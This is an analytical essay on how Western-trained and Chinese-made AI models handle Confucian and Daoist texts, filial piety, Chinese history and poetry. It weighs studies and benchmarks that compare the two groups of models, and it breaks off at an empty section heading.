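# How Western-trained generative AI represents traditional Chinese philosophy, art and values

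## How the models are trained, and the traditions in question

Generative AI is software that produces text or pictures on request. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people have used such programs to translate the Confucian classics, explain Daoist ideas, describe scroll paintings and make new pictures in the same style. The best-known programs come from American companies and were trained mostly on English text. Scholars in China, and some in Europe and America, complain that they blur the meanings of Chinese philosophical terms, misrepresent traditional family duties and miss the conventions of Chinese painting. Whether the complaint is fair depends partly on how the programs work and partly on how to interpret old texts that Chinese readers themselves have argued over for two thousand years.

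### Language models

A large language model learns from a very large amount of text to predict, and so to produce, text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Developers first cut the text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or, in Chinese, single characters. During training the program takes a run of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure compares that forecast with the token that actually followed, and adjusts the program's internal numbers to reduce the error. For a text x₁, x₂, … the error is the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), so a token with a high forecast probability adds little and a surprise adds a lot. For Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the training text came to 18 trillion tokens, according to Wang, Jo and Mimno (2025), in *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?*

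Training favours common wording. Suppose that nine in ten English pages on *ren*, the central Confucian virtue, call it "benevolence", and the tenth explains why that translation is poor. A model that fits those pages well will produce "benevolence" about nine times in ten, and nearly always if the chatbot's settings make it pick the most likely word. This is how a model comes to reflect its training data, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) says mirror the cultural context they come from.

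A model fresh from this stage continues documents and does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on sample conversations. Raters then pick the better of two answers to the same question, and a second program, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Further training shifts the original model towards high-scoring answers. Many developers now use another model for some of the rating.

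A bad answer about Chinese philosophy can come from either stage of training. The training text may have held little about a term, or it may have held plenty, including commentaries, and the chatbot still gives a two-line definition because raters liked tidy ones. The two cases look the same to a user, but adding Chinese text to the training data would help mainly with the first.

### Models that make pictures or answer questions about them

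A text-to-image model makes a picture from a written description. It learns from captioned pictures, most of them from the web. In a common design, the diffusion model, random noise is added to a picture during training, and the model estimates that noise using the noisy picture and its caption. Training reduces the squared difference between the estimate and the actual noise. The trained model can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step, guided by a user's description, until a picture remains. Some newer systems build a picture from tokens, much as a language model builds a sentence, but they also learn from captioned pictures.

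If a website captions a twelfth-century hanging scroll "Chinese painting, mountains, mist", the model associates those words with the scroll's brushwork. Chinese critics would discuss the same scroll in terms such as *qiyun* ("spirit resonance"), the vitality they look for in a painting. That term will steer the output properly only if enough of the training text connects it with the right pictures.

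A vision-language model takes images as well as text and answers in text. In a typical design, an image encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each into a list of numbers. A connecting layer converts those lists into the format the language model uses for tokens, and the language model predicts an answer from the patches and the question together. Developers train the combined system on captioned images and on questions and answers about images. An answer about a painting therefore draws on both the picture and training text about similar pictures, and a fluent paragraph about mist and emptiness in a scroll may depend very little on the scroll itself.

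### What "Western-trained" means

A Western-trained model comes from an American or European developer and is trained mainly on English-language data. A Chinese-made model comes from a developer based in China, whatever the language of its data. People use "Western-trained" loosely, without distinguishing between the developer's country, the language of the training data and the language of the prompt (the user's question or instruction), though each can vary independently.

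*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), for instance, applies the term to Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok, grouping them by developer. The developer's country matters because developers choose the data, recruit the raters and are subject to local laws, such as China's interim rules of July 2023, which require AI-generated content to uphold socialist values. But the country is a poor guide to the training text. Wang and colleagues reasonably count DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B as Chinese-developed, although DeepSeek made it by further training Llama, a model from the American company Meta, so Meta had chosen most of its training text.

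The complaint is really about the language of the training data, and outsiders know little about it. Liu, Bono and Pierri (2024) note in *Comparing diversity, negativity, and stereotypes in Chinese-language AI technologies* that Qwen's data include English as well as Chinese, and Wang and colleagues found that Chinese developers' technical reports disclose little about the mix. Chinese text also varies in kind, so a developer could add a large amount of Chinese news without adding any commentary on Confucius. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) trace an influence of state-controlled media on models' answers through the training data.

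Users choose the language of the prompt, and that choice can change a model's answers. Lu, Song and Zhang, whose work MIT Sloan describes, put the same questions in English and Chinese to GPT and to ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. The answers leaned towards an independent self and analytic thinking in English, and towards interdependence and holistic thinking in Chinese. In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, Osmonbekov (2026) reported that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers closer to Beijing's line when prompted in Chinese than in English. The difference between developers' models can also depend on the prompt's language. When *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* compared ratings of conduct in institutional dilemmas, DeepSeek's average was 0.48 points below that of the four American models in Mandarin, but 0.23 points below in English.

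Users can also give a model a persona prompt, which instructs it to answer as, say, a Chinese citizen. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) lists this "cultural prompting", along with pretraining and prompt language, as a way to fit a model to a culture. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared 20 models by developer's country, prompt language and assigned identity, and found that each factor only slightly reduced the models' resemblance to American survey respondents. Its explanation for this is speculative because the companies keep their training data secret. The same difficulty recurs throughout the research, since outsiders can switch to another developer's model or prompt in another language but cannot retrain a commercial model on different text to see what changes.

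### The three teachings and their books

Writers on traditional China commonly speak of three teachings: Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism. Kenyon College's *Chinese Religion* says the label was in use by the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) and cautions that it leaves things out. Confucius (traditionally 551–479 BCE) taught about ritual, character and good government. The best-known record of his teaching is the *Analects*, twenty chapters of sayings and short dialogues. Tradition credits the book to his disciples, but several historians find that it attracted little interest before the late second century BCE. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confucius* concludes that the early sources support more than one coherent version of his teaching.

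Daoism is both a philosophy and an organised religion. Its most famous book, the *Daodejing*, has about five thousand characters in 81 short chapters on the *dao* (literally "way") and how to live and rule in accord with it. Some scholars think Laozi, the supposed author, never existed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laozi*, the text reached a fairly stable form by the middle of the third century BCE, after a long period in which different collections of sayings circulated.

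Buddhism reached China as trade across Asia grew in the later Han dynasty (which ended in 220 CE). It developed Chinese schools, including Chan, better known abroad by its Japanese name, Zen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chan Buddhism* records that a twelfth-century emperor compared the three teachings to the legs of a bronze ritual vessel, which is useless if any leg is missing.

### Why Classical Chinese is hard to read

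The *Analects* and the *Daodejing* are in Classical Chinese, a terse written language that differs greatly from modern Chinese. It has, in effect, no native speakers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Translating and Interpreting Chinese Philosophy* (2015). Its verbs have no tense, its nouns have no plural form, and writers often leave out the subject. The two characters 咬人, "bite man", make a complete sentence, and the reader has to work out from context who or what did the biting. Early texts also had no punctuation, and competent readers can disagree over whether a line is a statement or a command.

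A single character in classical Chinese can have many meanings. Stanford University's *Classical Chinese*, an introductory course, lists seven uses of 食, including "food", "edible", "to eat", "to live off" an income and "to feed" someone. The character 方 means "square" and, by extension, "region", "direction", "upright" and "prescription". Scribes also wrote one character in place of another that sounded like it. In the opening of the *Analects*, for example, 說, normally "speak", stands for 悅, "pleased". A reader who takes 說 literally would think Confucius is asking whether study is a speech, rather than whether it is a pleasure.

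The first six characters of the *Daodejing*, 道可道非常道, illustrate all these difficulties. Word for word, they read "way can way is-not constant way". The second 道 has to be a verb, but translators differ on its meaning. D. C. Lau's 1963 translation has a way that can be "spoken of", while James Legge's 1891 translation has one that can be "trodden". Translators must also choose between "a way", "the way" and "ways", because the Chinese doesn't mark the difference. Wang Bi, a third-century CE commentator, reworded the opening when explaining it, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, five of the six English versions it compares translate his wording rather than the text itself. A language model that learned the line from English translations has probably also learned much of Wang Bi's interpretation.

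Other commentators read the book differently. The commentary attributed to Heshang Gong, probably from the second century CE, reads it as a guide to nourishing one's vital energy and governing a state. The *Xiang'er* commentary, from around 200 CE, treats Laozi as a god. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a count of some seven hundred commentaries. Zhu Xi (1130–1200) also interpreted the *Analects* through a theory of cosmic pattern and energy that took shape many centuries after Confucius, and schools across East Asia taught his interpretation. A chatbot's answer can therefore be faithful to one of these traditions but wrong according to another.

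Both American and Chinese models have had difficulty with classical Chinese. *人工智能的语言优势和不足* (高, 党 and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE-4 were more accurate than students on modern Chinese texts but less accurate on classical poetry and prose. Newer models have since replaced both.

### The complaint

The most common Chinese criticism of these models concerns their training data. Li (2024), in *Research on the Dissemination of Chinese Excellent Traditional Culture*, warns that large models from Western developers may mix Chinese concepts with Western systems of symbols and spread a Western-centred view of civilisation. Li's main example of distortion is a set of AI-made versions of a famous drinking poem, which bloggers had posted on Chinese video and social sites. Li does not say which programs made them, and does not test any models. A December 2025 *People's Daily* report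 by 王, *大模型如何更懂“中国话”* ("How can large models better understand Chinese?"), quotes Zhao Yanjun, a manager at the Chinese AI company iFlytek, who argues that long training on English gives a model an "English-style" logic that leads to errors on ideas such as "dampness" in Chinese medicine. The argument is plausible, but iFlytek sells a Chinese alternative.

Liu and colleagues, who work in Milan, likewise write that English corpora inherently reflect Western values. They cite a test on traditional Chinese medicine in which Chinese-made models averaged 78.4% and Western ones 35.9%. The test compares models by developer, so it cannot by itself show which part of their training produced this large gap. *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, by Wang, Jiao and colleagues, uses the term "cultural dominance" for a problem found in GPT models, which gave answers suited to English-speaking countries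 when users asked questions in other languages. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, warns that skewed data can lead models to repeat a Western canon in philosophy and marginalize other traditions. *An Investigation into Value Misalignment in LLM-Generated Texts for Cultural Heritage*, by Bu, Wang and colleagues (2025), also raises concerns about distorted historical facts and oversimplification.

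Some Chinese scholars also criticize Chinese models, which makes it harder to blame the West alone. 何 and 张 (2024), in *主流大语言模型呈现中华文化符号*, examined how ChatGPT, Google's Bard and two Chinese chatbots present the symbols of Chinese culture. In both the foreign and domestic products, they found plenty of traditional humanities and ancient technology, "data voids" about modern China, and familiar stereotypes. Lou, in *The Transformation of Knowledge Production, Interpretation, and Distribution Mechanisms*, faults DeepSeek for inaccurate information and biased data in humanities research.

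The two claims to examine are that models misrepresent Chinese traditions and that English training data is the reason. Testing the first requires a standard of misrepresentation and someone competent to apply it. The tests then cover models' knowledge of the classics and their handling of *dao*, benevolence and filial piety, followed by the values they express, and then paintings and pictures of Chinese people. The cause can be examined only once it is clear which failures are real and which of them Chinese-made models share.

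## What counts as misrepresentation, and who can judge it

A model misrepresents a Chinese concept, work or practice when its output gives a reader or viewer a false idea of it. This can happen in at least five ways, and people who complain about AI often don't distinguish between them.

### Five kinds of failure

A *factual error* is a statement that is false however one interprets the tradition. Bu and colleagues showed heritage professionals an answer that dated the Buddhist statues of Qiongzhu Temple in Kunming to the Southern Song dynasty (1127–1279). The statues date from the Qing (1644–1912), which can be checked in a good reference book.

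A model picks the *wrong sense* of a word when it chooses a real meaning that doesn't fit the passage, and the error is usually clear from the context. The character 孝 (*xiao*) normally means filial piety but can also mean mourning dress. The phrase 戴孝 means "to wear mourning", so a model that translates it as "to wear filial piety" has picked the wrong sense.

*Flattening* reduces a concept with several senses to one general modern word. It is harder to judge because a flattened answer is often true, and every short answer leaves something out. A reasonable test is whether the answer would lead the reader to believe something false. "Kindness" may be an adequate translation of *ren* on a museum label for children, but a student who relies on it will be puzzled when Confucius explains *ren* as a return to ritual.

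*Substitution* replaces a Chinese concept with a Western one, which brings in assumptions the original lacks. Teachers often compare concepts, and that is not wrong in itself. But a reader who learns only that *tian* ("Heaven") is the Chinese word for God will probably picture a creator who stands outside the world, which the early Confucian texts do not describe.

A *stereotype* applies a familiar image to a whole people or artistic tradition. A few real examples don't justify it, because the image may fit some people or works but not the rest.

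Each of these is different from having unusual values. Suppose a user asks whether to move an ageing father into a care home. The chatbot explains filial piety accurately, then recommends the care home because the user's own happiness comes first. Many Chinese people would object to the advice, but nothing the chatbot said about filial piety was false. A model's advice may also match the priorities of most Chinese people even though the model misquotes Confucius. The distinction is less clear when a user asks the model to speak for others. "What would most people in China do?" is a question about a population, so a reply that gets the population wrong is a factual error.

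### Three answers about filial piety

The following answers to the question "What is filial piety?" are constructed examples. No model produced them.

> "Filial piety means loving your parents and being good to your family."

This is flattening, because nothing in it is false but it leaves out the respect, burial, mourning and offerings to ancestors that *xiao* also covers. A reader would conclude that any affectionate family practises *xiao*, and would not see why the *Analects* contains an argument about how many years a son should mourn.

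> "Filial piety is the Chinese form of the commandment to honour your father and mother. By obeying their parents, children obey God."

This is substitution because the second sentence adds a divine lawgiver, and the *Analects* does not present the duty as God's command. The comparison in the first sentence is defensible and could help a Christian reader.

> "Filial piety is the reason Chinese people never question their parents."

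This stereotypes more than a billion people. It also misstates the concept, since the *Analects* tells children to remonstrate gently with parents who are in the wrong. A survey of families would test the claim about Chinese people, but checking the claim about the concept requires reading the text.

### Four possible standards

The easiest standard to apply is a reference translation. A program compares the model's translation with a published one, such as James Legge's, and counts the words and phrases they share. Anyone can repeat the test and get the same score. But the score only measures resemblance to one translator. A model that opened the *Daodejing* with Lau's "spoken of" would score lower against Legge's "trodden", though it had made no mistake. A high score may only mean that the model memorised Legge's translations, which are out of copyright and widely available online.

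A panel of specialists can assess an answer that matches no published version, and is much better placed than a word-counting program to notice flattening or substitution. Its verdict depends on who sits on it and how far they agree. Raw agreement can mislead. If two judges each marked 65% of answers as faulty, entirely at random, they would still agree on 0.65² + 0.35², or 54.5%, of them. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa:

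κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Judges who agreed on 80% of those answers would score (0.80 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545), or about 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Checking agreement is especially important when experts judge paintings. Even a perfect score wouldn't prove the judges right, since people who studied under the same teachers may share the same mistakes.

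A population survey can establish what people now believe and do, so it is good evidence against a stereotype and the natural standard for judging a model's values. It cannot settle what a word meant in the fifth century BCE, because most respondents have no special knowledge of the question. Its results also apply only to the population sampled.

Finally, a government can set an official definition. Comparing a model's answers with that definition shows whether the model complies, but not whether the definition is accurate. Official views can also change while texts such as the *Analects* stay the same. In 1974 the Chinese Communist Party was running a national campaign to criticise Confucius. Forty years later Xi Jinping called traditional culture the "root and soul" of the nation, in a remark that Li quotes with approval.

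### A hard case: the Erlitou site

Erlitou is a Bronze Age site in Henan province, discovered in 1959. The culture named after it dates from roughly 1900 to 1500 BCE. Ancient histories place the Xia, traditionally China's first dynasty, in part of the same period and region. But those histories were written many centuries later, and nobody has found writing at Erlitou that names its rulers.

When Bu and colleagues asked a model how the Erlitou site was related to the Xia dynasty, it treated the link as settled. They criticized the answer as too certain, without calling the link false. This was the right criticism, because scholars disagree about the link, partly along national lines. Most Chinese archaeologists identify Erlitou with the Xia, while most Western scholars have reservations. Chen and Gong (2018), in *Erlitou and Xia*, attribute the dispute partly to differences in how the two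 sides reason and use historical records.

Some people in China also doubt Erlitou's connection to the Xia dynasty. Xu Hong, who headed the excavation team, has repeatedly stressed how little anyone can know about it. In *Recasting the past*, an October 2019 article in the state newspaper China Daily, an expert calls it "highly possible" that Erlitou was the Xia capital but regards the question as open. A harsher article in Sixth Tone, an English-language magazine from Shanghai, describes a "self-reinforcing loop of speculation" in which scholars declared the Erlitou culture to be Xia culture, then used its pottery and bronzes to define what Xia objects looked like. In *Unveiling the Mystery of the First Dynasty*, the archaeologist Li Min (2025) argues that polarised views have limited scholars' understanding of the Xia.

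The model's answer therefore misrepresents the state of the scholarship, whether or not it is right about the site. It is also a poor example of Western bias, because it presents the majority view among Chinese archaeologists as settled, which a model could easily have learned to do from Chinese sources.

The four standards give different results here. A reference translation doesn't help because no ancient history mentions a site that archaeologists discovered in 1959. A survey would count how many people believe in the link, but their belief is not evidence about a Bronze Age town. The closest thing to an official definition is probably the name of the museum that opened there in 2019, the Erlitou Site Museum of the Xia Capital, and by that standard the model was right. A panel is the best of the four, but its verdict could depend on its members, since archaeologists who accept the majority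 Chinese view might not have objected to the answer.

### What the 65% figure counts

The Erlitou answer is one example from a much larger test, in which Bu and colleagues found misalignment in over 65% of the texts. That figure is not the share of answers about Chinese culture that Western models get wrong.

The test used five small models: Meta's Llama 3, Mistral from France, and Qwen, Baichuan 2 and Yi from China. Mistral did slightly better than the three Chinese models, and Llama did worst. Since Western models came both first and last, the ranking gives little support to the idea that Western training is the problem. All five are far weaker than the chatbots of late 2026. The paper links to the base versions of the models, which haven't had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. If Bu and colleagues ran those versions, many of the bad answers may have had little to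 do with culture.

Heritage professionals chose keywords, GPT-4o turned them into questions, and the professionals corrected these, leaving 1,066. Most concern Asian heritage, but some cover the Benin Bronzes, pottery from the Kongo and a Confederate statue, so the 65% is not a rate for China. Each model answered every question ten times, in at most 70 words, and the majority of its answers determined the label. GPT-4o then sorted the answers into types of misalignment, using examples that people had labelled. The professionals checked a sample of the roughly 30% that it classified with confidence. They judged the other 70% themselves, in two rounds with different judges, and settled disagreements by discussion. The procedure is careful, but the paper doesn't report how often the judges agreed before discussion.

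The larger difficulty is what counts as misalignment. Bu and colleagues use eight types, and only some of them involve a false idea of anything:

- Inaccurate detail is factual error.
- Cultural misunderstanding covers mistakes about the meaning of symbols and concepts, so it takes in wrong senses and some substitutions.
- Cultural reductionism is close to flattening.
- A knowledge gap can be an invented answer, but it can also be an honest admission that the model doesn't know.
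- Premature certainty is the fault in the Erlitou answer.
- Historical bias and selective narration are both forms of one-sidedness. The answer about the Confederate statue fell under selective narration because it welcomed the statue's removal and left out the case for keeping it.
- Contextual irrelevance means a vague or generic reply that misses the point of the question.

Contextual irrelevance was the most common type, but the professionals rated its potential harm lowest, at 2.76 on a scale from 1 to 5. Inaccurate detail was the second most common type and had the highest harm rating, at 4.47. So the 65% combines serious errors with many answers that were merely unhelpful.

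The 70-word limit probably raised the count, since a short answer has little room for opposing views, but it doesn't excuse every error. When asked to compare *hanfu*, the traditional dress of the Han Chinese, with the Korean *hanbok*, Llama answered that *hanbok* designs tend to be simple and *hanfu* designs complex. The professionals marked this as reductionism, because *hanbok* for weddings and the court can be elaborate and *hanfu* varied with period, occasion and class. They were right, and a more accurate answer would have fitted into 70 words.

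### The official position in China

The worry among Chinese academics that Western models endanger traditional culture has some merit. If millions of people abroad first learn about Confucius from a chatbot, a few foreign companies greatly influence what they learn, and a mistake can spread widely before any scholar notices it. Li's 2024 article proposes that people with extensive cultural knowledge review AI content at every stage, and that China develop its own models using local data.

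Besides inaccuracy, Li warns that generative AI could erode "ideological control and narrative authority", and that models such as ChatGPT may promote "non-mainstream ideologies". These concerns are separate from accuracy and can conflict with it. A historian's account of how emperors used filial piety to encourage political obedience, for example, might be accurate but outside the mainstream. Li wants AI content to be accurate and to match the core values of traditional culture, but doesn't explain who decides when these two aims conflict.

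The state has partly decided what counts as misrepresentation for models offered to the public in mainland China. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, set detailed tests of the 2023 requirement to uphold socialist values. Companies including Alibaba's cloud business, Baidu, Baichuan and iFlytek helped draft it. Under the heading of socialist core values, it lists content to avoid: subversion, harm to the image of the state, separatism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity, false and harmful information, and anything else the law prohibits. To pass, a model had to keep at least 90% of its sampled answers free of these and 23 other risks, which range from discrimination to breaches of copyright.

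The list does not mention Confucius or filial piety. A developer could fully comply with it using a chatbot that explains both badly, so compliance is very little evidence against misrepresentation.

Two other provisions are more relevant. TC260 told developers to bring their models' output closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". The confident answer about Erlitou, which Bu and colleagues marked down, would probably meet that standard in China. Developers also had to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should not refuse, including questions on Chinese beliefs, culture, customs and history. The model could refuse no more than 5% of a sample of these. This guards against chatbots that avoid every sensitive subject, but the test only counts refusals and doesn't assess the quality of the answers.

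### Which Chinese culture?

Another objection to an official definition, or to any other single standard, is that "Chinese culture" is plural. Mainland China uses Simplified characters, while Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao use Traditional ones. Vocabulary also differs by region. For example, a pineapple is a *boluo* on the mainland and a *fengli* in Taiwan.

Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Bias*, used such words to test 11 models between October 2024 and May 2025. Some of the models were trained mainly on English, others on Simplified or Traditional Chinese. The researchers gave each model definitions of 110 items that have different names in mainland China and Taiwan, and asked for the word. They asked each question 15 times in each script. They counted an answer as correct if it used the word from the region that uses that script, "misaligned" if it used the other region's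 word, and incorrect otherwise.

Every model except Breeze, which was made for Traditional Chinese, was correct significantly more often in Simplified Chinese. When the question was in Traditional characters, models gave the mainland word at least three times out of 15 for an average of 37.5 of the 110 items, while they made the opposite mistake for only 4.4. A reader in Taiwan would therefore often have received mainland vocabulary, including from models trained mainly in English.

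In another task, Lyu and colleagues gave the models 20 names, half of them common on the mainland and half in Taiwan, and asked which person to hire. Most models picked Taiwanese names more often, so the bias did not always favour the mainland. A single score for how well a model handles "Chinese" would have hidden both results.

The objection applies at least as strongly to philosophy as to vocabulary and names. Confucians have called Buddhist monks unfilial for leaving their families, and Buddhists have replied that a monk's merit helps his parents more than a grandson would. Both positions are Chinese, so a writer who begins a sentence with "Chinese culture holds that" has usually taken a side. China's rules for AI also involve a choice of this kind. TC260 asked developers who use foreign text to balance it with domestic text, and its word for "foreign" (境外) includes Hong Kong, Macao and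 Taiwan.

Still, having several valid readings does not make every answer acceptable. When Lyu and colleagues described a pineapple in Traditional characters, Alibaba's Qwen-1.5 called it a papaya, which is wrong in both mainland China and Taiwan. Their distinction between misaligned and incorrect answers also applies to philosophy. A reader who prefers Wang Bi can fairly complain of a misaligned answer if a chatbot explains the *Daodejing* only as Heshang Gong did. Explaining the book as a reply to Plato would be incorrect, because no Chinese commentator supports that reading.

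## What models know of Chinese classics, history and poetry

Knowing facts about a tradition is different from understanding its concepts. A language model, like a student, can recite the line in which Confucius explains *ren* as a return to ritual, and give its chapter number, without being able to explain what it means. Factual knowledge is much easier to test, because anyone can look up who wrote a poem. Most of the research is on factual knowledge, where American models do better than their critics suggest, though usually worse than Chinese models.

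### A quiz for ten models

The most direct comparison of Chinese and American models is *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, January 2026), which tested ten models on 629 questions in Chinese. Six of the models were Chinese: Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Max, Doubao, Lingguang and Wenxin Yiyan 5.0-Preview, a version of Baidu's ERNIE. The four American models were GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The researchers turned off web search and extended reasoning, in which a model writes out its working before it answers, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training.

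The quiz had 456 multiple-choice, 144 fill-in-the-blank and 29 short-answer questions. Nearly half were about general traditional culture, such as festivals, and the rest covered literature, history, poetry, opera and famous people. On average, the Chinese-made models led by 6.52 percentage points on multiple choice, 10.71 on fill-in questions and 16.38 on short answers.

Every model scored at least 89.69% on the multiple-choice questions, with GPT-5.1 scoring lowest. Fill-in scores ranged from 100% for several Chinese models down to 75.69% for Grok 4, and short-answer scores from 82.76% for Kimi-K2 down to 20.69% for GPT-5.1. The American models did worst on literary classics, poetry and famous people. In the other three categories they got about 7% of the questions wrong, close to the Chinese models' error rate.

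Some of the mistakes are plain factual errors. When asked for any three poems about the Winter Solstice, GPT-5.1 included Han Hong's "Cold Food Festival" and Liu Zongyuan's "River Snow". The Cold Food Festival falls in early April. "River Snow" describes an old man fishing alone in winter, but it isn't about the solstice. Du Fu and Bai Juyi, two of the most famous Tang poets, both wrote poems about the solstice.

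Chinese models made mistakes too. Seven of the ten models failed a question on the Four Great Tragedies of the Yuan dynasty (1271–1368): all four American models, plus Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Wenxin Yiyan. The list is modern, and someone could know Yuan drama well without remembering which four plays are on it. The models also had to identify a man from a line of verse comparing his achievements with those of two Han dynasty generals. GPT-5.1 answered correctly, but DeepSeek-V3.2 and four others didn't.

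### Problems with the quiz

The short-answer result, which has the largest gap, is also the least reliable. There were only 29 questions, so each one moves a model's score by 3.4 points. GPT-5.1 answered 6 correctly (20.69%) and Kimi-K2 answered 24 (82.76%). The average gap of 16.38 points equals fewer than five questions per model, and much of it comes from GPT-5.1. If GPT-5.1 had answered 18 questions correctly, the American average would have been more than 10 points higher.

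The marking was also debatable. Two specialists in Chinese language and literature marked each short answer, and a third decided when they disagreed. Claude answered a question about the origin of the imperial calendar by explaining that the astronomical bureau compiled it, the emperor reviewed it and the court issued it nationwide. Both markers failed this as too brief, though they didn't identify anything false in it. Another question was about the origin of the eight-legged essay, the rigid form that examination candidates had to use under the Ming and Qing dynasties. The markers split over Grok 4's answer, and the third failed it for crediting the first Ming emperor with promoting the form. The reference answer was only that the Ming and Qing examinations required the style, which doesn't explain its origin.

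Liu and colleagues also misdescribe their results. They write that the gap was bigger on multiple-choice and fill-in questions than on short answers, but their figures show the opposite. The mistake doesn't change the scores, but it suggests that nobody checked the paper very carefully.

A more serious problem is that models may have learned the questions and answers during training. The paper traces the questions to a knowledge competition that a Xiamen University college held in 2018, with material posted online. A developer that collects more Chinese web pages is more likely to have included this material in its training data. Kimi-K2 answered all 600 multiple-choice and fill-in questions correctly, which is suspicious for a quiz of that length.

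The multiple-choice and fill-in gaps amount to about 30 and 15 questions per model and are in the same direction, so Chinese-made models of late 2025 probably did recall more facts of this sort. But a model that answers nine in ten multiple-choice questions correctly is hardly ignorant of Chinese culture.

### Harder tests

Several benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) also test more than quiz knowledge. *Fùxì* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) has 21 tasks in classical Chinese, including reading comprehension, tracing a line of verse to its source and composing poems. *AncientBench* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2025) has 28,707 multiple-choice questions and focuses on the writing that archaeologists have found on oracle bones, bronzes and bamboo slips. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 questions written by historians about the imperial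 examinations, which selected China's officials for some 1,300 years. All scores below are out of 100.

| Test | Best score | Worst score | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues: reading comprehension | Qwen-Max, 86.29 | Qwen2-0.5B, 36.19 | GPT-4o, 79.04 |
| Zhao and colleagues: open questions | GLM-4-Plus, 59.47 | Qwen2-0.5B, 3.70 | GPT-4o, 35.68 |
| Zhao and colleagues: writing in set forms | GPT-4o, 72.47 | Xunzi-Qwen2-7B, 0.00 | GPT-4o, 72.47 |
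| Zhou and colleagues: ancient characters | Qwen-14B, 51.00 | TongGu-7B, 36.05 | Llama 3 8B, 45.97 |
| Gao and colleagues: examination history | Qwen3-235B, 28.14 | Llama 4 Scout, 2.72 | Gemini 3 Pro, 26.71; Claude Sonnet 4.5, 12.99; GPT-5.2, 11.07 |

In the Fùxì results, GPT-4o was weak mainly at recall. It traced 24% of lines of verse to their source, against 58% for Qwen-Max. Given a book's title, it named the author 10% of the time, against 30% for GLM-4-Plus, another Chinese model. On multiple-choice questions about idioms in context, the three models were within two points of each other. A small Qwen model that the researchers had trained for the job marked the open questions, and it agreed well with human markers (a kappa of 0.76).

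GPT-4o had the highest average score for writing in set forms. It did much better than Qwen-Max at *ci*, a kind of lyric in which the name of a tune fixes the length and tones of each line. But the scoring was based on correct form. For couplets, it only checked that the second line had the right number of characters, so a dull or meaningless line could pass.

In another Fùxì task, models had to explain idioms, and a program measured how closely their wording matched a reference explanation. InternLM2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, scored 85.53, while GPT-4o scored 3.02 and GLM-4-Plus 2.03. The gap clearly exaggerates any difference in understanding. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the small model's training data contained more of the relevant texts, so it was probably repeating a dictionary.

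AncientBench is less informative about American models, and tells us very little about the large chatbots most people use, because the only American model it includes is Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. Llama came sixth of nine overall but first on questions that depend on context, with a score of 62.41. TongGu, designed for classical Chinese, came last. Graduate students averaged 55.13, but each answered only 50 questions, and they did worse than every model on the meanings of words. On pronunciation, several models scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

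### Questions set by historians

The imperial examination study is closer to real scholarship. Its tasks are to define a term, set out facts, argue about a historical question and write an examination essay. Historians drew up a checklist for each question, with about 27 items on average. Some items earn points, and others deduct them for faults such as inventing a source. The formula is:

score = max(0, (points earned − penalties) / points available) × 100

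DeepSeek-R1 applied the checklists, although it was also one of the 18 models tested. On a sample of 50 answers, its scores correlated at 0.77 with those of human experts.

A top score of 28 out of 100 is better than it looks, because historians also scored low when working from memory. Gao and colleagues recruited about 20 history professors and doctoral students, who averaged 29.33 from memory and 60.67 with books. In the same comparison, the best American model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 34.17 and the best Chinese model, Qwen3-235B, scored 33.97, slightly above the specialists' average from memory and far below their average with books.

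Gao and colleagues conclude that Chinese models are superior on this benchmark, which is true on average. But Gemini 3 Pro was within 1.5 points of first place in the main results, and a detailed breakdown in the same paper gives it a score of 29.29, which would put it first. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored far below Gemini, so the American models differed more from each other than the best American model did from the best Chinese one.

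The wording of the prompt also affected scores a lot. When the prompt included an instruction to analyse each question by what, why, when, who, where and how, Claude's score doubled from 12.99 to 26.01, although its knowledge of history had not changed. A 27-item checklist favours long, thorough answers, so some of the low scores probably reflect brevity more than ignorance.

Nearly all the models were poor at presenting the views of different scholars. Most met between 2% and 12% of the checklist items on this, and the best, the Chinese model GLM-4.6, met 23%. Both American and Chinese models had this weakness, which is similar to the fault in the Erlitou answer.

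The essay task shows the difference between knowing the form and understanding the content. One question asked for an eight-legged essay on a line from the *Analects* in which Confucius complains that the stupid used to be straightforward and are now merely deceitful. Almost every model, even Llama 4 Scout, produced the required opening sections. The essay checklist covered structure, period style and the characters that exam candidates had to avoid because they appeared in emperors' names. A model could therefore satisfy it with a shallow reading of Confucius.

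### Recall and understanding

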